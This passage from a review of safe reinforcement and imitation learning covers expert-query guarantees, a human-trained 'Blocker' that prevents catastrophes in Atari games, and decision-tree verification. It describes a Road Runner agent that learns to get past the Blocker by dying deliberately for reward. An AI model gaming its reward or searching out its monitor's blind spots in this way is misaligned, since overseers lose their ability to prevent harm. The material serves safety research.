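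The paper allows two versions of this condition. The stricter version requires that a good learner make no more than a fixed number of mistakes, even if an opponent picks each situation to cause as many as possible. The looser version requires only that the class can't produce every possible pattern of actions on ever larger sets of situations, but then the situations must be reasonably spread out. For example, a learner might know the rule "brake if the car ahead is closer than some fixed distance" but not know the distance. An opponent who can choose distances with unlimited precision can always pick one that the learner is still unsure about, so the rule fails the stricter version. It meets the looser one because distances that are spread out rarely fall within the shrinking range where the learner is unsure.

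The algorithm has two parts:

1. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy and follows one chosen at random according to the weights. At random moments it also queries the expert, then lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. Before acting, it looks for an earlier query in a similar situation to which the expert responded with the action it is about to take. If there is none close enough, it queries the expert.

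The first part limits how often the learner departs from the expert, and the second limits how much harm each departure can do. Together they make both the regret and the share of steps with queries approach zero as T grows.

How fast this happens depends on n, the number of measurements that describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). With one measurement and a million steps, these expressions equal 0.01 and 100,000. With ten measurements they equal 0.52 and about 720,000, so the learner would query on most steps and still have little protection. Halving the 0.52 would take about two million times as many steps. A camera image has far more than ten measurements, though a good summary might need only a few.

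The learner has to recognise when a situation is unlike those it has queried, though it doesn't need to know L or how best to describe a situation. The theorem assumes this ability, which the failure detectors discussed earlier often lack. If the program's measure of distance puts a white lorry in low sun close to an empty bright road, the learner will drive on without a query. A different description of the two scenes would put them far apart, but someone has to find it.

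The result also compares the learner only with the expert, so if the expert has an even chance of causing a catastrophe during the run, the learner can have the same chance and still have no regret. The researchers suggest that it may be better not to build an application if there is no expert who is almost always safe.

### Actions that cannot be undone

The 2024 model compares the learner with the expert in the same sequence of situations. If the learner turns a car onto the wrong side of a motorway, the comparison is therefore with an expert who is already on the wrong side, even though a good driver would not have made the turn. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes this limitation by comparing the learner's whole run with the run the expert would have had from the same starting point. The learner also has to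 earn reward, so it can't stay safe by doing nothing useful.

A problem called "Heaven or Hell" illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. A learner that can only find out by trying cannot know beforehand which is which, and it gets only one attempt. If it can ask an expert, one query is enough to identify the right action.

The proof has three steps. The first converts an ordinary learning algorithm that receives the right answer after every decision into one that receives it only at randomly chosen moments. The second adds the rule of querying the expert in unfamiliar situations, which gives the protection against catastrophe described above. The third shows that any algorithm with this protection across all tasks of the given kind also gets nearly as much reward as the expert, even when some actions are irreversible.

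Under the same conditions on the expert's policy and on similar situations, the learner's average shortfall in reward per step and its rate of queries both approach zero. This holds without restarts and with an unlimited number of possible states. Earlier guarantees of this kind for irreversible tasks covered only a finite number of states, where a learner could eventually query the expert in each one. The bound still depends on n. With ten measurements and a million steps, the new bound for avoiding catastrophe is about 530,000 queries, ignoring constant factors.

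### Training a substitute for the supervisor

All of these guarantees need an expert who stays on call. Human time is expensive, so one option is to train a program to do the expert's job. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tried this in three Atari games with reinforcement learning agents, aiming for no catastrophes at all, even during training.

A person watched a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours and blocked every catastrophic action before it took effect. Each time, the program carried out a safe action instead and penalised the agent. The researchers then trained a network, the Blocker, to copy the person's decisions. They set its threshold low enough to catch every catastrophe in the data, though this meant it also blocked some safe actions. The Blocker replaced the person for the next 12 to 24 hours of training, which ran at full speed.

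| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | With human, then Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the agent's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on Level 1 | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Pong, the same Blocker stopped other agents, including one that had earlier been trained with rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

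The first Blocker for Road Runner worked well early on, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating Level 1. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but the agent eventually found another through random exploration. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. The training data probably contained nothing similar. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20, which still left about 100 deaths per million frames.

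This failure is the usual covariate shift with an added incentive. When an agent earns reward for getting past the Blocker, its exploration amounts to a search for the Blocker's mistakes. An imitation learner gets no such reward, so it has less incentive to find those mistakes, but reinforcement learning from corrections could bring the problem back.

The experiment also showed why the blocking has to continue. Agents that received a large penalty for catastrophes, but faced no blocking after the first phase, kept causing them. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. Agents that always chose their most likely action attempted no catastrophes with training switched off, but attempted 0.079 per game with training on. A team that keeps retraining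 a policy therefore can't assume that a fault it has removed won't return.

The human time needed to train a Blocker is the time per label, multiplied by the number of frames seen per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes needed. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. An agent that already avoided the zone would attempt a catastrophe only once in about 100,000 frames, so training the Blocker would take 110 days. The safer the initial policy is, the more human time it takes to collect examples of what to block. Saunders and colleagues also suggest dealing with this problem of rare failures by seeking out catastrophes on purpose.

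They also chose only catastrophes that a person can prevent at the last moment. Evans's *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently* gives the counterexample of a truck speeding on a slippery road, which can't brake in time once the danger is visible. The supervisor would have to block much earlier, when the truck is only going too fast. Such wide margins may also be easier for a Blocker to learn.

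Researchers are still studying who should intervene. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains an intervention agent alongside a robot's policy. The agent decides when to step in, what to do and when to hand back control, but a human can still take over as a final safeguard.

### Proving properties of a simpler copy

Another approach is to prove that the finished policy is safe. This is very hard for a large neural network, because the proof has to cover every possible input. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) therefore copies the network into a decision tree, a chain of questions such as "Is the ball left of the paddle?" that ends in an action. It then proves properties of the tree.

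VIPER is a form of DAgger in which a trained network is the expert and a decision tree is the learner. Unlike plain DAgger, it also uses the network's estimate of how much reward each action will bring. It samples a state more often when the worst action there would lose more reward. The tree hardly needs to learn a state where every action is about equally good, but it must get a state right if one action there loses the game. Bagnell similarly suggested training on how hard each mistake is to repair.

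VIPER produces smaller decision trees than plain DAgger, which makes them quicker to check. For a perfect score in Atari Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes, while DAgger needed one with 7,967.

In a toy version of Pong with one paddle and a wall at the top, VIPER produced a 31-node decision tree that played perfectly in tests. A proof that the paddle never misses had to cover every starting position with the ball in the upper half of the screen and moving with at least a minimum vertical speed. Formulas can describe the game exactly because each branch of the tree fixes the action and the ball moves in straight lines between bounces. A program called Z3 used these formulas to search for any start from which the ball would not return to the upper half within 40 steps. If no such start exists, the same argument applies after each return, so the paddle never misses.

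Z3 found a counterexample: when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle wavered from side to side and could miss. The researchers found a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action and added a node with a safer one. Making the paddle slightly longer also solved the problem. After either change, Z3 proved that no counterexample remained. Each check took under five seconds. The perfect test scores had not revealed the fault. The original network didn't lose from that position, but nobody could say whether it had faults elsewhere.

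The other proofs were more limited.

| System | Size of tree | What the researchers proved | What the proof does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong, after the repair | 31 nodes plus the added one | The paddle never misses | Very slow balls |
| Cart balancing a pole | 3 nodes | The pole stays close to upright for ten steps | Later steps, and errors in a simplified model of the motion |
| Cart and pole, with a different expert | 3 nodes | The system settles at its target from any start very close to it | Starts further away, and errors in the model |
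| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | At five chosen states, small changes to the input leave the action the same | Whether the tree ever loses |

They had no mathematical model of the Atari game, so they couldn't prove that the tree never loses. The tree also worked from a few numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball, instead of the image. For a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, they extracted a tree with 9,757 nodes that earned 4,014 points, compared with the network's 4,189, but reported no proof about it.

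*MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER's tree extraction to several agents that act together, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees don't give the best possible performance for their size. *Towards Mixed Optimization for Reinforcement Learning with Program Synthesis* (2018) proposes repairing a program that fails its check and then training a policy to copy the repaired program. The policy would learn the correction, but the proof would cover only the program, so the new policy would need its own check.

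Even with better trees, the two main obstacles to proving safety are that a proof needs a precise definition of failure and a trustworthy model of the surroundings. Toy Pong has both, but for a car that works from camera images, someone would have to write down how cyclists behave and which patterns of pixels show a cyclist.

### Comparing the guarantees

Among the approaches meant for high stakes, only verification gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how safe the expert is, and it has worked on the smallest systems. Guarantees that cover much more general settings require an expert who remains available after deployment.

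| Approach | What it guarantees | Main assumptions | Do expert queries continue after deployment? | Is it relative to the expert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining when stakes are low | A small average shortfall, expected but not proved for neural networks | No few decisions matter, and retraining outpaces harm | Yes, as a supply of new training data | No, relative to an ideal model |
| Cohen and colleagues | Events that are extremely unlikely under the expert stay unlikely | The true expert is among the models, and the computation is feasible | Yes, ever more rarely | Yes |
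| Plaut and colleagues, catastrophe only | The added chance of catastrophe approaches zero in long runs | A learnable expert, and local generalisation | Yes, on a shrinking share of steps | Yes |
| Plaut and colleagues, irreversible actions | The average shortfall in reward approaches zero in long runs | The same | Yes, on a shrinking share of steps | Yes |
| Saunders and colleagues | Nothing formal | The Blocker recognises every catastrophe in time to prevent it | No, the Blocker takes over | Yes, it copies the person's decisions |
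| Bastani and colleagues | The proved property, for every state the proof covers | An accurate model of the surroundings, and an exact definition of failure | No | No |
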